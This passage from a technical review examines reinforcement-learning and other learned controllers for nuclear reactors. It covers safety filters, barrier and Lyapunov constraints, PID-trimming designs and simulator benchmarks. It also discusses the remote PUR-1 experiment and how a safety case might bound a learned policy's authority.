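and the constraint is that its discounted sum must average zero or less. But this cost is negative whenever the fuel is well cooled. Ignoring discounting, one comfortable step at a DNBR of 2.5 contributes −1.2, which cancels four steps at a DNBR of 1.0, where cooling fails. Park also limits how fast power may change, and a long period at steady power can cancel a brief violation of that limit in the same way. The indicators that Sun and colleagues use can't cancel because they are never negative. Park could get the same protection by counting only the positive part of each cost.

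### Later attempts on salt-cooled and water-cooled reactors

Sun and colleagues also tried their approach on the full SAM simulator, with a policy retrained at finer time steps and a cap on how much its power command could change per step. The policy followed demand until the inlet temperature neared its limit. Then its commands began to oscillate and made other plant variables unstable. They suspect that the fast model caused the problem. They had fitted it only to smooth changes in demand, and it may miss how sharply a reactor responds to sudden changes in reactivity.

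A later design enforces safety limits outside the policy. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025) train a policy to plan power output and pump maintenance for a simulated 280-megawatt salt-cooled reactor. A separate program, called a reference governor, tests each power target on a fast model of the plant and changes the target if the model predicts that a limit would be broken. The limits are a minimum flow of 720 kilograms per second in the primary pump and 1,000 in the secondary pump, and a maximum temperature of 890 kelvin (617 °C) at the heat exchanger's secondary outlet.

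In one demonstration, the governor adjusted the target as intended, and its fast model predicted that the temperature would stay within the limit. When SAM simulated the adjusted target, the temperature still exceeded the limit, because the fast model had slightly underpredicted the temperature during power changes. Lim and colleagues conclude that the model's accuracy limits how effective the governor can be.

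*Generating Daily Load-Following Operation Scenarios by using Pre-trained Reinforcement Learning* (Bang and Kim, 2026) relies on a wide margin for daily load following in the APR1400, a large Korean pressurised water reactor. The plant must keep its axial shape index, which measures how unevenly the top and bottom halves of the core share the power, between −0.3 and 0.3. At either limit, one half produces nearly 1.9 times as much power as the other. Bang and Kim first train a network to imitate operating plans in which the index stays within ±0.2. They then refine it with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on the index and ending any run early if the index reaches 0.5.

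After the imitation stage, the network produced a plan in which the index peaked at 0.216, slightly higher than in any example it had learned from but still well below 0.3. A margin like this is a simple way to absorb imitation errors, but it doesn't limit how large they can be.

Bang and Kim can exactly enforce another limit, on rod insertion. When their program generates rod movements for the example plans, it corrects any position that would break this limit. The limit applies to the rods themselves, so the program only has to compare two positions. The axial shape index depends on how the core responds to the rods, so enforcing a limit of that type requires predicting the response.

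### How a safety filter works

A safety filter makes such a prediction for every command. The designer first picks a function h of the plant's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For a power limit of 110%, h could be 110 minus the current power in percent. The filter then requires every command to satisfy the barrier condition

dh/dt + α × h ≥ 0

The margin h is allowed to fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all at the limit. With α = 0.5 per second, it can shrink by at most half every 1.4 seconds, so in principle it never reaches zero. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on robots, generalises the condition by allowing any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 to replace α × h.

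If the policy's command meets the condition, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise (u − u_proposed)², subject to dh/dt + α × h ≥ 0

The result is the permitted command closest to what the policy wanted.

The Holos-Quad microreactor can serve as an example, although Tunkle and colleagues used no such filter. Suppose power is at 106%, the limit is 110% and α is 0.5 per second. Power is already rising by 0.8 percentage points per second with the drums still. With the drums near their most effective angle, turning them outward at u degrees per second adds about 8u points per second by the prompt jump formula. The policy proposes 0.4 degrees per second. The filter's calculation is:

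- The margin h is 110 − 106 = 4 points.
- Power may rise by at most 0.5 × 4 = 2 points per second.
- The proposed command would raise it by 0.8 + 8 × 0.4 = 4 points per second, which is too fast.
- The largest permitted speed solves 0.8 + 8u = 2, so u = 0.15 degrees per second.

The drums still turn outward, but more slowly. One second later power is at about 108%, the margin is 2 points, and power may rise by only 1 point per second. If the policy had proposed 0.1 degrees per second at the start, the filter would not have changed it.

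The filter has to update often enough because the condition describes a continuous process. With α = 0.5 per second, power can pass the limit if the filter updates less than once every two seconds. If the drums held the speed of 0.15 for three seconds, for example, power would reach 112%.

### Where a filter can fail

Some states look safe but leave the filter no acceptable command. At 109% power and 240 pcm, for example, the Holos-Quad will pass 110% power whatever the drums do, so "power below 110%" is not a usable safe set for this reactor. The designer has to choose an h that also excludes states with too much reactivity, so that from every state in the set, at least one command keeps the plant inside it. Finding such an h is usually the hard part. A small set is easier to defend, but *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that a larger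 one can make the filter less conservative.

Safety filters are also harder to design when a command acts with a delay. Turning a drum changes power almost immediately, but it changes fuel temperature only after the extra power has had time to heat the fuel. At first, the command hardly affects the temperature's rate of change, so the filter can't use it to meet the simple barrier condition. Control engineers have developed higher-order conditions for this case, which also include how the rate itself is changing. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites several of them, along with work on filters that trap a system in an unwanted resting state, set it oscillating, or let some of its variables grow without limit. In a large reactor, for example, a filter could keep total power within its limit while xenon drives power back and forth between the top and bottom of the core.

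The filter also depends on the accuracy of its model. If the model in the Holos-Quad example always underestimates the rise in power by half a percentage point per second, the filter intervenes only when the true margin is already too small, and power can settle at 111%. In general, a constant prediction error ε lets the state settle as far as ε/α past the limit. A designer can tighten the condition by the largest possible error, but this requires a trustworthy bound on that error.

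### Park's filtered controller

Park sets three limits: the DNBR must be at least 1.3, the fuel's metal tube must be no hotter than 344 °C, and power must change by no more than 5% per minute. Park first trains the agent to imitate a PID controller, and this imitation cut the initial violation rate from 45% to 3%. Park then trains the agent with looser limits that tighten to their final values over 20,000 episodes, and switches on the filter for the last stage.

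The tests compare three controllers over 3,000 simulated seconds. The first, the baseline, is a PID controller with cautious gains. The second is the learned policy alone, which Park condensed into 18 gains, six for each of three power ranges, so it runs without a neural network. The third, called the "Ensemble", has three parts. A PID controller with gains 2.5 times the baseline's moves the rods, the learned policy coordinates the feedwater and the turbine valve, and a neural network that predicts the plant's behaviour adds an early correction. The filter checks the combined command. Park says the filter makes the higher gains acceptable because it bounds the overshoot.

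The simulated plant deliberately differs from the model the controllers are based on. Four physical parameters are changed by 5% to 15%, which Park calls a 10% mismatch. In the step test, the target power jumps between 100% and 80%. In the ramp test, it moves from 100% to 50% and back at 5% per minute.

| Test | Controller | Total absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Peak error | Lowest DNBR |
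|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | PID | 27.27 | 2.44% | 16.2% | 2.577 |
| Step | Learned policy | 16.66 | 1.00% | 15.4% | 2.430 |
| Step | Ensemble | 6.65 | 1.54% | 40.4% | 2.153 |
| Ramp | PID | 34.47 | 1.59% | 5.0% | 2.577 |
| Ramp | Learned policy | 17.68 | 0.89% | 10.7% | 2.560 |
| Ramp | Ensemble | 9.14 | 0.40% | 5.0% | 2.579 |

Park's main result is that the Ensemble cut total absolute error by 75.6% in the step test and 73.5% in the ramp test compared with PID. In the ramp test, the Ensemble also did better than PID on every other measure of error except the peak, which was equal. The step result depends heavily on the measure. Root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, fell by only 37%, and the peak error was two and a half times as large as with PID. The learned policy alone did better than the Ensemble on both of these measures.

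It is also unclear how much the learning contributed to the Ensemble's tracking, because a PID controller moves the rods and Park didn't test that controller on its own with the higher gains.

### Is the safety certified?

Park describes the 40.4% peak as a deliberate trade-off, with the filter allowing overshoot in exchange for speed, and considers it safe because DNBR stayed far above 1.3. This is consistent with Park's definition of the safe set, which contains no limit on power. The lower DNBR suggests that power overshot upward, reaching about 120% if the target was 80%, or 140% if the target was 100%. Tunkle and colleagues ended any simulated run at 110%. A real protection system would probably have tripped the reactor, so a controller that allows such a peak isn't ready for a plant.

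The peak is also very hard to reconcile with the limit of 5% per minute, if the errors are percentages of full power. A root-mean-square error of 1.54% over 3,000 seconds adds up to a total squared error of about 7,100. Closing a gap of 40.4 points at 5 points per minute would take eight minutes and add about 264,000, 37 times as much. Power would have had to move at 3 points per second or more, over 180 points per minute, to match the reported root-mean-square error. Even if a 20-point jump in the target closed half the gap, the rest would have had to close at about 24 points per minute.

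The other two controllers have the same problem. After a 20-point jump in the target, a controller that keeps to the limit of 5% per minute needs four minutes to catch up. Two such jumps in 3,000 seconds produce a root-mean-square error of at least 4.6%, and all three controllers had far smaller errors. Unless Park smoothed the target before measuring the errors, none of them respected the limit in the step test. In that case, their tracking scores measure how well they followed the target while breaking a constraint that Park calls hard.

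Why didn't the filter prevent this? Park combines the limits into one function:

h = min(DNBR − 1.3, 344 − tube temperature, 0.05 − |rate of power change|)

These margins have different units. The last one can never exceed 0.05, while the lowest DNBR margin in the tests was about 0.85. The rate limit should therefore have determined h almost all the time, and the filter should mainly have limited how fast power could change. A confusion of units might explain the result, because the formula gives no unit of time for the 0.05. If the simulator, which runs in one-second steps, applied it as 5% per second, a change of 3 points per second would be within the limit. The filter's model might also have been wrong.

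Park supports the claim of zero violations with DNBR figures alone. The results do not include tube temperatures or rates of power change.

The guarantee depends on the neural network that simulates the plant, which the filter uses to calculate how a command will change h. Park reports an average error of 1.2% for the network's predictions of power and 2.1% over all 24 variables, but gives no error for the rates of change that the filter needs. The training data covered ramps of up to 5% per minute and steps of up to 20%, so an excursion of 40 points was probably outside the range the network had learned. Park says that work on estimating the network's uncertainty is ongoing. Until it is done, the filter can at most certify that commands are safe for the simulated plant, which doesn't establish that they are safe for the real reactor.

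### Training for stability

A Lyapunov function offers another way to build a limit into training. Like height in a bowl, it is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. Suppose its value never increases as the reactor's state changes. If the reactor starts at a value of 10 and every unsafe state has a value above 10, it can't reach an unsafe state.

Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, derive the Lyapunov function from the network that estimates future reward. If rewards are zero at the target and negative elsewhere, the negative of this estimate is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at the target. They add constraints that push this function to stay positive and not to increase over time. In their tests of four algorithms, including PPO, SAC and DDPG, the constraints raised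 rewards and reduced overshoot and variation in every case.

The reactor in the title is almost certainly a chemical one. Neto and colleagues work mainly in chemical and process engineering and list process control among their keywords. Many papers on "unstable reactors" are about chemical plants, including the polymerisation study with the fixed penalty of 1,000. A chemical reactor can run away when heat speeds up the reaction that produces it, which resembles positive temperature feedback in a nuclear core. But a chemical reactor has no delayed neutrons, prompt critical threshold or xenon, so success with one is weak evidence that the method would work across a nuclear reactor's range of timescales.

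The method also encourages stability without proving it. The function is estimated by a network and may have the wrong shape in states that training rarely visited. Load following adds another difficulty because each new power target moves the function's minimum, which can make its value jump upward.

### Letting the policy only trim a PID controller

Engineers can also limit what the policy is able to do. In this design, a PID controller runs the plant and the policy adds a correction:

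command = PID output + learned correction

In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* (2025), Rigby, Wagner and colleagues tested a learned signal that helps a PID controller hold a steam generator's outlet temperature during simulated load-following, with power changing by 9% to 15% per minute. Of the algorithms they tried, PPO with a dead zone that removes very small corrections gave the best combination of accuracy and steadiness. A deep Q-network, the type of algorithm that Lipton and colleagues found to forget old disasters, resisted disturbances well but responded inconsistently when the temperature started off target. The policy takes about a millisecond per decision.

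Rigby and colleagues then made the learned signal fail. When the signal disappeared, the controller still performed strongly because an ordinary PID loop remained. It performed less well when the signal froze at a fixed value. A frozen correction keeps pushing the plant in a direction that was right only earlier, and the PID controller's integral term must build up an equal and opposite push to remove the error. In both cases, the PID controller kept the system stable and eventually returned it to a steady state.

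The safety of this design depends on how large the correction is allowed to be. If the PID controller can cancel the largest possible correction with room to spare, an engineer can study the worst case with ordinary methods, without understanding the network. This approach fails if the correction can exceed what the PID controller can counter. A frozen signal is also a fairly mild fault, because a policy that keeps sending wrong and changing corrections could excite an oscillation that a constant correction would not.

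A tight cap also limits how much learning can improve control, since the policy can only refine a controller that already works. That is probably a reasonable trade-off for a first use on a real plant. In a similarly cautious experiment on Purdue University's research reactor in July 2026, the reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout, according to the news agency NucNet.

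## How have learned controllers performed in simulators and on a real reactor?

A learned controller is worth the extra safety work only if it controls the reactor better than the simple controller it would replace. Almost all the evidence comes from simulators, and the Holos-Quad study has the most detailed comparison with PID.

### Holos-Quad: better at sharp turns, worse over hours

Tunkle and colleagues trained every policy on the same 200-second power pattern and then tested it on three new ones. The short test also lasts 200 seconds but changes power more steeply. The low-power test goes down to 30% of full power, although power in training never fell below 55%. The long test mixes very slow and very sharp ramps over 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours. The table gives the average power error, in percentage points of full power, and the total angle through which the drums turned.

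| Controller | Error, short test | Error, low-power test | Error, long test | Drum movement, short test | Drum movement, long test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.0064 | 92° | 97° |
| Learned, one speed for all drums | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 92° | 97° |
| Learned, eight separate speeds | 0.13 | 0.21 | 2.22 | 228° | 2,471° |
| Learned, eight speeds, penalty for uneven movement | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 101° | 352° |
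| Learned, one copy per drum | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 95° | 96° |

The 0.68 is not comparable with the rest of its column, because that run probably ended after about 1,550 seconds.

On the two 200-second tests, the policy with a single drum speed had about 60% less error than PID while moving the drums about as much. Most of the gain came at the corners, where the target suddenly changes from one ramp to another. At one corner in the low-power test, PID was off by more than 2 points. Tunkle and colleagues acknowledge that such corners may be unrealistic. Their training pattern covers 70 points of power change in 200 seconds, an average of 21 points per minute, while the limit in Park's study is 5% per minute. The policy's clearest advantage is therefore in manoeuvres that grid operation may rarely require.

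Both controllers received the current power and the next target, but the policy also received the drum angle and the previous power reading. PID can recover the previous reading through its derivative term, so it lacked only the angle. The angle determines how much reactivity the next degree of rotation will add, and Tunkle and colleagues suggest that having this information may explain the policy's good low-power results. A PID controller whose gains changed with drum angle would have the same information. Without a comparison against one, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from the extra measurement.

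The long test reversed the ranking, with PID's average error about 40 times smaller than the single-speed policy's. PID's total error over five and a half hours was only slightly higher than in the 200-second low-power test, so nearly all of it must have come from the sharp ramps. PID was almost exact on the long plateaus because it keeps turning the drums until the error disappears. A neural network has no such rule, so if it commands a slight turn when power is exactly on target, power drifts until the error is large enough to cancel that turn. A small bias like this probably explains the policy's steady offset.

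An offset of 0.26 points is about 57 kilowatts in this reactor, which is not dangerous in itself. Tunkle and colleagues consider anything below 1% acceptable, and the PID controller had the largest momentary error in the long test. They are more concerned that the policy evidently doesn't work by directly minimising the error, which makes its behaviour harder to explain. They chose not to train the policy on the long pattern because they wanted to see how well it would generalise.

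The design that gives each drum its own copy of one policy had the lowest long-test error of the learned controllers, and it kept the drums together. In the paper, its best network appeared after about 1.5 million simulated steps, against 2.8 million for the policy with eight separate speeds, so it trained 1.9 times as fast. Its error on the short test was three times that of the eight-speed policy and slightly worse than PID's. Tunkle and colleagues attribute the larger error to the random actions used in training, since each drum had to learn alongside seven others that were moving erratically. The University of Michigan described the results more favorably, reporting that the design trained at least twice as fast as a single agent with only a slightly higher error.

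Controllers can also improve on PID without learning. The University of Michigan's *Nuclear microreactor controller offers autonomous load following* (2025) describes an algorithm based on physics rather than AI, which followed load with an error of 0.234% in high-fidelity simulations while keeping to safety constraints. This error can't be ranked against Tunkle and colleagues' 0.15 because the simulators differ. However, a detailed simulator is a harder test than a point model, and the learned policies haven't yet been tested in one.

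### Noisy readings and a stuck drum

Tunkle and colleagues also added random noise to the power reading, with a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points, and ran each noise level 50 times. The single-speed policy and the one-copy-per-drum design soon outperformed PID as the noise increased, and they moved the drums less. The university reported savings in control cost of up to 150%. A reduction can't exceed 100%, so this probably means PID moved the drums up to two and a half times as much as the learned controllers did.

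PID's settings explain much of this result. Its derivative gain of 0.3 multiplies the difference between successive readings, and noise makes that difference large even when power is steady. With one-second steps, the noise in the drum speed that PID commands is

0.378 × (newest noise) − 0.3 × (previous noise)

Noise with a standard deviation of 2 points produces a standard deviation of 0.97 degrees per second in the commanded speed, about twice the speed cap. Noise alone would therefore push the drums to their maximum speed about 60% of the time.

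Tunkle and colleagues tuned the PID controller on a noise-free pattern and trained the policies on clean readings, so neither had an advantage. But an engineer who expected such noise would filter the signal or lower the derivative gain, and Tunkle and colleagues say that practical controllers would probably use filtered measurements. The test therefore shows only that the policies tolerate noise better than an unfiltered PID controller tuned without noise.

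In another version of the long test, one randomly chosen drum stayed at its starting position. With one policy copy per drum, the other seven moved together and compensated, which requires each to contribute about a seventh more reactivity. The policy that set eight separate speeds soon had few drums left to control power with. Tunkle and colleagues plot only the learned controllers for this test, but PID would probably have handled the stuck drum too, because it responds to the power error whatever the cause. A stuck drum is a mild fault, and they didn't test the more dangerous case of a drum turning outward by itself.

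### A boiling water reactor against a worst-case design

Chen and Ray chose a stronger opponent than PID. H-infinity control is a method for designing a controller around the worst disturbance. For a given controller, engineers calculate the largest possible value of

√(∫ error² dt / ∫ disturbance² dt)

and then look for the controller that makes this value as small as possible. If the value is 0.5, no disturbance can produce an error more than half its own size by this measure, provided that the plant behaves like the linear model used in the design.

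Chen and Ray's boiling water reactor model is strongly nonlinear, so a guarantee derived from a linear model may not hold far from the operating point, and a learned policy could do better. Chen and Ray report that their learned policy outperformed the H-infinity controller in a majority of test cases, which covered disturbance rejection, stability under perturbation and tracking of a power target.

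The learned controller did better than the H-infinity controller in most cases. That is a reasonable standard for performance but a poor one for safety, because one bad response could matter more than many slightly better ones. The learned policy also has no worst-case bound of its own. The model behind both controllers uses a single group of delayed neutrons. It also leaves out xenon, which Tunkle and colleagues consider justifiable over such short timescales.

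### A submarine that loses its pumps

A learned policy might be more useful after a fault, when the plant no longer behaves as its designers assumed. On a submarine with a pressurised water reactor, losing a coolant pump can force the reactor to shut down, which protects the core but cuts off the vessel's reactor power. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative, in which a learned controller runs the reactor on natural circulation. Natural circulation cools a reactor without pumps, because hot water rises and cooler water sinks, but it removes less heat than pumped flow and changes as the vessel tilts.

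The simulated loop has two legs, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters. The heaters, which can only be on or off, represent the reactor. The policy's inputs are the tilt angle and the temperature of each leg at the current step and the two before it. It receives a reward for every heater that is on and a fixed penalty when the water exceeds a temperature limit.

Montana and colleagues report that the trained policy kept the temperature below the limit from every starting condition they tried, including tilts of 35 and 50 degrees. In one run, they tilted the loop by 35 degrees and later reduced the cooling from a heat exchanger. The policy switched off heaters after each change. They compared it only with other learned policies, so it is unclear whether a simple thermostat rule would have done as well.

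Their robustness test uses deliberately unhelpful noise instead of random noise. The fast gradient sign method shifts the policy's inputs x by a small amount ε in the most harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

L measures the policy's uncertainty about which action to take, so the method shifts the observed state to one in which the best action is unclear. During training, this shift corresponded to a temperature error of 1 kelvin. As the errors grew in testing, the policy trained this way lost reward more slowly than one trained without noise. A third policy, trained with ordinary random noise, was more cautious and kept fewer heaters on.

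With errors of 4 kelvin, the policy held the temperature below the limit after the initial transient. But Montana and colleagues also write that it couldn't keep to the limit at noise levels above those used in training. Both statements can be true if the water exceeded the limit during the transient and then cooled back below it. In a reactor that would still be a violation, because safety limits also apply during transients.

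Montana and colleagues also tried to make the policy readable. They recorded 6,000 of its decisions and trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about temperatures, to predict them. A tree 11 questions deep matched the policy up to 97% of the time using only the two current temperatures. They say this tree couldn't control the loop because it ignores the earlier readings. A proof about the tree would also not cover at least 3% of the policy's recorded decisions.

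The tree showed that the policy, strangely, turns on all the heaters when one leg is much hotter than the other. Montana and colleagues argue that this is not a concern, because the physics of the loop prevents such a large difference. But if the sensor in one leg failed and read far too low while the other leg was hot, the policy might still turn on all the heaters. They didn't test a failed sensor, but finding this behavior before deployment is a good argument for this kind of inspection.

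Heaters are also much easier to control than a reactor core. A heater stops producing heat as soon as it is switched off, but a core keeps producing decay heat after shutdown, and a loop without pumps has less capacity to remove it. The simulator also omits delayed neutrons and reactivity feedback, so the study is better evidence about controlling an unusual cooling loop than about controlling a reactor.

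### A language model that writes rod commands

*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* describes a controller trained without reinforcement learning. The controller is a small language model, with 360 million parameters, that writes control rod movements as text. In training, it first learned what valid commands look like, then which commands produce a requested change in power. The training examples came from KOMODO, a simulator that represents how power varies across the core. For each amount of training data, the researchers tested the model in 2,000 separate runs and counted a run as successful if power ended close enough to the target.

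The model came within 1% of the target in 6.0% of runs when trained on 1,000 scenarios and in 92.0% when trained on 100,000. The variance in results fell about 500-fold, and no run in the largest test missed the final power by more than 10%. After being adapted to PyRK, a point kinetics simulator, the model succeeded in more than 94% of runs.

A success rate of 92% means about 160 misses in 2,000 runs. A PID controller would normally correct such a miss over the next few seconds, but each test is a single manoeuvre, so the results don't show whether the model could correct its own errors. The score also depends on the final power, so a run could count as a success even if power overshot before reaching an acceptable value.

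The training data covered four types of rod movement evenly, yet the model moved a single bank (a group of rods that travel together) in 95% of its runs. The paper takes this to mean that the model found the most reliable strategy. That may be right, but the score doesn't measure uneven power or fuel use, which could both result from repeatedly using one bank.

The paper also argues that reinforcement learning doesn't suit the nuclear industry because the industry can't let a controller learn on a plant and can't simulate every unusual case. The policies described here learned entirely in simulators, so the first objection doesn't apply to them. The second applies equally to the paper's language model. The paper says that its results do not cover abnormal operation or sensor faults, and it presents the model as one component among other safeguards.

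### PUR-1: a real rod and very little power

The first test on a real reactor used PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Its core has sixteen fuel elements and three control rods and sits in water that circulates naturally, according to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026). PUR-1 was convenient because it is the first US reactor licensed for fully digital instruments and controls. The Tomorrow's World Today article *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing* compares its output to that of about ten microwave ovens, or roughly 10 kilowatts.

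Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced the experiment on 13 July. Researchers from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois linked the reactor in Indiana, high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia in real time. From Idaho, they sent commands that made small adjustments to an auxiliary control rod to smooth out fluctuations and hold power steady. Nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand, and the reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout.

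In the experiment, the team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic control loop. They then made the loop "further autonomous", in the laboratory's words, with a reinforcement learning model that ran in software simulating the reactor's physics. It is unclear from this description whether the model chose each rod movement, adjusted the settings of the existing loop, or worked out a strategy in the simulator that other software then applied.

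Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) leaves unclear whether a learned policy controlled the reactor. It describes the reinforcement learning model as simulating the physics, which would make it a model of the reactor instead of a controller. The demonstration would be the first known case of a learned policy controlling a reactor's power only if the model chose the rod movements.

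In March, GAIN (2026), a US Department of Energy initiative, published slides from Purdue describing a plan to train AI on physics models and live PUR-1 data and then test semi-autonomous control. The slides show a device on a linear actuator next to the reactor's regular control rods. This may be the auxiliary rod, but the slides come from a separately funded project. Purdue and Argonne National Laboratory had earlier built an algorithm that predicts PUR-1's neutron flux with an average error below 1%, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). That is accurate enough for monitoring, but control also requires predicting the effects of the controller's own actions.

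Idaho National Laboratory's announcement includes no tracking error, no comparison with the simpler loop and no figure for the delay between the sites. Delay could matter a great deal in other reactors. In Chen and Ray's boiling water model, for example, an extra 0.6 seconds would delay every command by another quarter of an oscillation. Delay matters much less in a reactor with steady power and small fluctuations.

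Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, describes the experiment as a first for the United States. The achievement is mostly in engineering, since commands from another state moved a real rod in a licensed reactor while the safety systems could have overridden them at any moment. But ordinary controllers already hold power steady well, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether learning improves control.

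### Why good results may not carry over to a power plant

A point model hides uneven power. It also makes a stuck drum look easier to handle than it is, because in a real core the neighbouring drums would have to do more of the compensating. But training in a detailed simulator is slow. If each one-second step took a minute to compute, the 2 million steps used for the single-speed policy would take almost four years on one processor, or more than four months on ten. Tunkle and colleagues therefore expect researchers to keep training on point models and then check the results in detailed ones.

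The simple simulator of the Holos-Quad reactor has inconsistent parameters. Helium flows through the model at 17.5 kilograms per second, entering at 795 kelvin and leaving at 1,106, which would remove 28 megawatts of heat, but the reactor is rated at 22 megawatts. This may have little effect on power tracking, because the model's reactivity feedback depends on changes in temperature. It would matter more for a policy that had to respect a temperature limit.

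One load of Holos-Quad fuel lasts 3 to 20 years, and as it burns up, the drums generally have to be turned further out to produce the same power. One degree of rotation adds half as much reactivity at 150 degrees as at 90 degrees. The drum angle was a useful input to the policy in the short tests, but it could lead to wrong actions as the fuel ages. Each drum probably turned only about 12 degrees in a short test, so training likely covered a narrow range of angles. Years later, the policy would have to handle combinations of angle and power that were not in its training. PID doesn't use the angle, so its response would be slower or faster than intended, but predictable.

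Some evidence suggests that burnup can expose a weak policy. Radaideh and colleagues trained two algorithms, proximal policy optimisation and A2C, to position the drums of another simulated microreactor as its fuel aged. Proximal policy optimisation kept the reactor within 10 pcm of critical and the ratio measuring uneven power at about 1.002, within the limit of 1.02. A2C exceeded that limit at some stages of burnup.

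Sensors can fail in ways that random noise doesn't imitate. If a detector always reads 2 points low, a controller holds the true power 2 points too high, and averaging the readings doesn't help. Tunkle and colleagues list biased measurements as a next step for their work. Timing errors are a particular problem for their policy because its two power readings are supposed to be exactly one second apart. If they are two seconds apart, power appears to be changing twice as fast as it really is. A control loop that runs through several distant computers would have to prevent this error.

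Many events never appear in training. The Holos-Quad patterns all start from steady full power, with a fixed coolant flow and inlet temperature, so the policies were not trained on a slowing compressor or a restart after a trip. According to the University of Michigan, load following is relatively simple to model, while conditions during start-up change quickly and are harder to predict. Montana and colleagues suggest training separate policies for different faults, but this requires a simulator that can reproduce each fault and a reliable way to identify which one has occurred.

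Tests on PUR-1 avoid the errors of a simulator, but the reactor's low power leaves out much of the physics that makes a power plant hard to control. Its ten kilowatts would take an hour to warm a tonne of water by about 9 degrees, so a small adjustment barely changes the core's temperature. In the Holos-Quad, by contrast, the drums have to cancel a large temperature effect within a single 200-second power change. Xenon, boiling and fuel-cooling limits also have almost no effect on a reactor as small as PUR-1.

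Weak feedback does make PUR-1's power harder to hold steady. A power reactor with negative feedback tends to settle by itself after a small disturbance, whereas PUR-1's power keeps drifting until something brings reactivity back to zero. Holding it steady is therefore a fair test of small, careful corrections, but it doesn't show how a policy copes when heating in the core counteracts its commands and the core's response changes hours later.

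## What evidence would justify letting a learned policy control a plant?

In the PUR-1 experiment, a wrong command could move only one auxiliary rod in a very low-power reactor, so the researchers could proceed without knowing much about how a learned model would behave in a power plant. A power plant needs a safety case, a set of claims with evidence for each. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) offer a framework for building a safety case for a learned policy. They argue that training with safety constraints does not provide systematic assurance over the whole life of the system.

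| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The policy's authority is bounded | physical limits on what it can move, how far and how fast |
| Its worst command is survivable | an accident analysis in which it does all the harm its actuators allow |
| It behaves well in the intended range | tests, operating hours and, for small networks, proofs |
| Monitors detect departures from that range | measured rates of missed and false alarms |
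| A simple controller can take over | handover tests from the states that the policy leaves behind |

Bounded authority and a survivable worst case are the best place to start, because engineers can establish both without understanding the network.

### Assume the worst command

Safety analyses of nuclear plants already assume that the controller can fail. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for a Westinghouse pressurised water reactor, lists a malfunction of the reactor control system as a possible cause of an uncontrolled rod withdrawal, and the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* makes the same assumption for another large reactor. As the rods move out, power rises and the fuel heats up, but negative feedback from the hot fuel limits the rise while the protection system responds. For a withdrawal at low power, the U.S. EPR report requires that the reactor stay within its DNBR limit,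 that no fuel melt at its centre, and that the fuel's metal tube stretch by no more than 1%.

This kind of analysis applies whether a broken relay or a neural network withdrew the rods, provided that the network can't move them faster or further than the analysis assumed. The equipment therefore has to enforce those limits, since a cap in the policy's own software could fail along with the policy. A NuScale filing published by the NRC treats the maximum speed of rod travel as a design limit of the plant. In the Holos-Quad study, the cap of 0.5 degrees per second exists only in the simulation, and in a real plant the motor or gearbox would have to enforce it.

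A slower command can be more dangerous than a faster one. NuScale analyses the withdrawal of a single control rod in its small pressurised water reactor. A fast withdrawal quickly triggers a trip on the rate of power increase, but a slower one can avoid that trip and keep heating the coolant until temperature or pressure reaches its own limit. These slower cases produce the smallest cooling margin, though NuScale calculates that even then the fuel stays adequately cooled and doesn't melt.

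The Holos-Quad figures show the same effect. If all eight drums turn outward at full speed, power passes 110% in about two seconds, and the core warms by only about a tenth of a degree. If they take an hour or more, feedback offsets nearly all the reactivity they add. With constant coolant flow, the core would be almost 40 degrees hotter by the time power reached 110%. A power trip alone would not catch most of that warming, so the plant would also need a temperature trip.

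Analysts also have to consider combinations of commands. In one NuScale case, the pressuriser spray works normally and holds pressure down, which delays the high-pressure trip and lets the fuel get hotter. A policy that controls both the rods and the spray could produce this combination by itself. With eight separate drums, the most harmful command might be an uneven one that leaves total power normal. Detectors around the core would have to measure the difference in power between its sides. For a single rod withdrawal, NuScale allows for uneven power by basing the power-rate trip on the lowest detector reading.

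An analysis for a learned policy should also start from the worst state that the plant's operating limits allow, because the policy may have spent hours moving the plant into an unusual state before its worst command. In its analysis of dropped rods, NuScale varies the initial power, rod positions, coolant flow and balance of power between the top and bottom of the core. Equipment outside the policy should enforce the operating limits.

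In some of NuScale's dropped-rod cases, the reactor doesn't trip. The normal control system moves other rods to restore power, and power briefly overshoots. The size of the overshoot depends on the controller, so engineers who replaced the controller with a learned policy would have to recalculate the overshoot.

### A survivable fault can still add risk

The worst-case argument relies on the trip working, which it occasionally won't. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, define a demand as a plant condition that requires a safety system to act. The frequency of demands that the trip fails to meet is

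accident frequency = demands per year × probability that the trip fails on a demand

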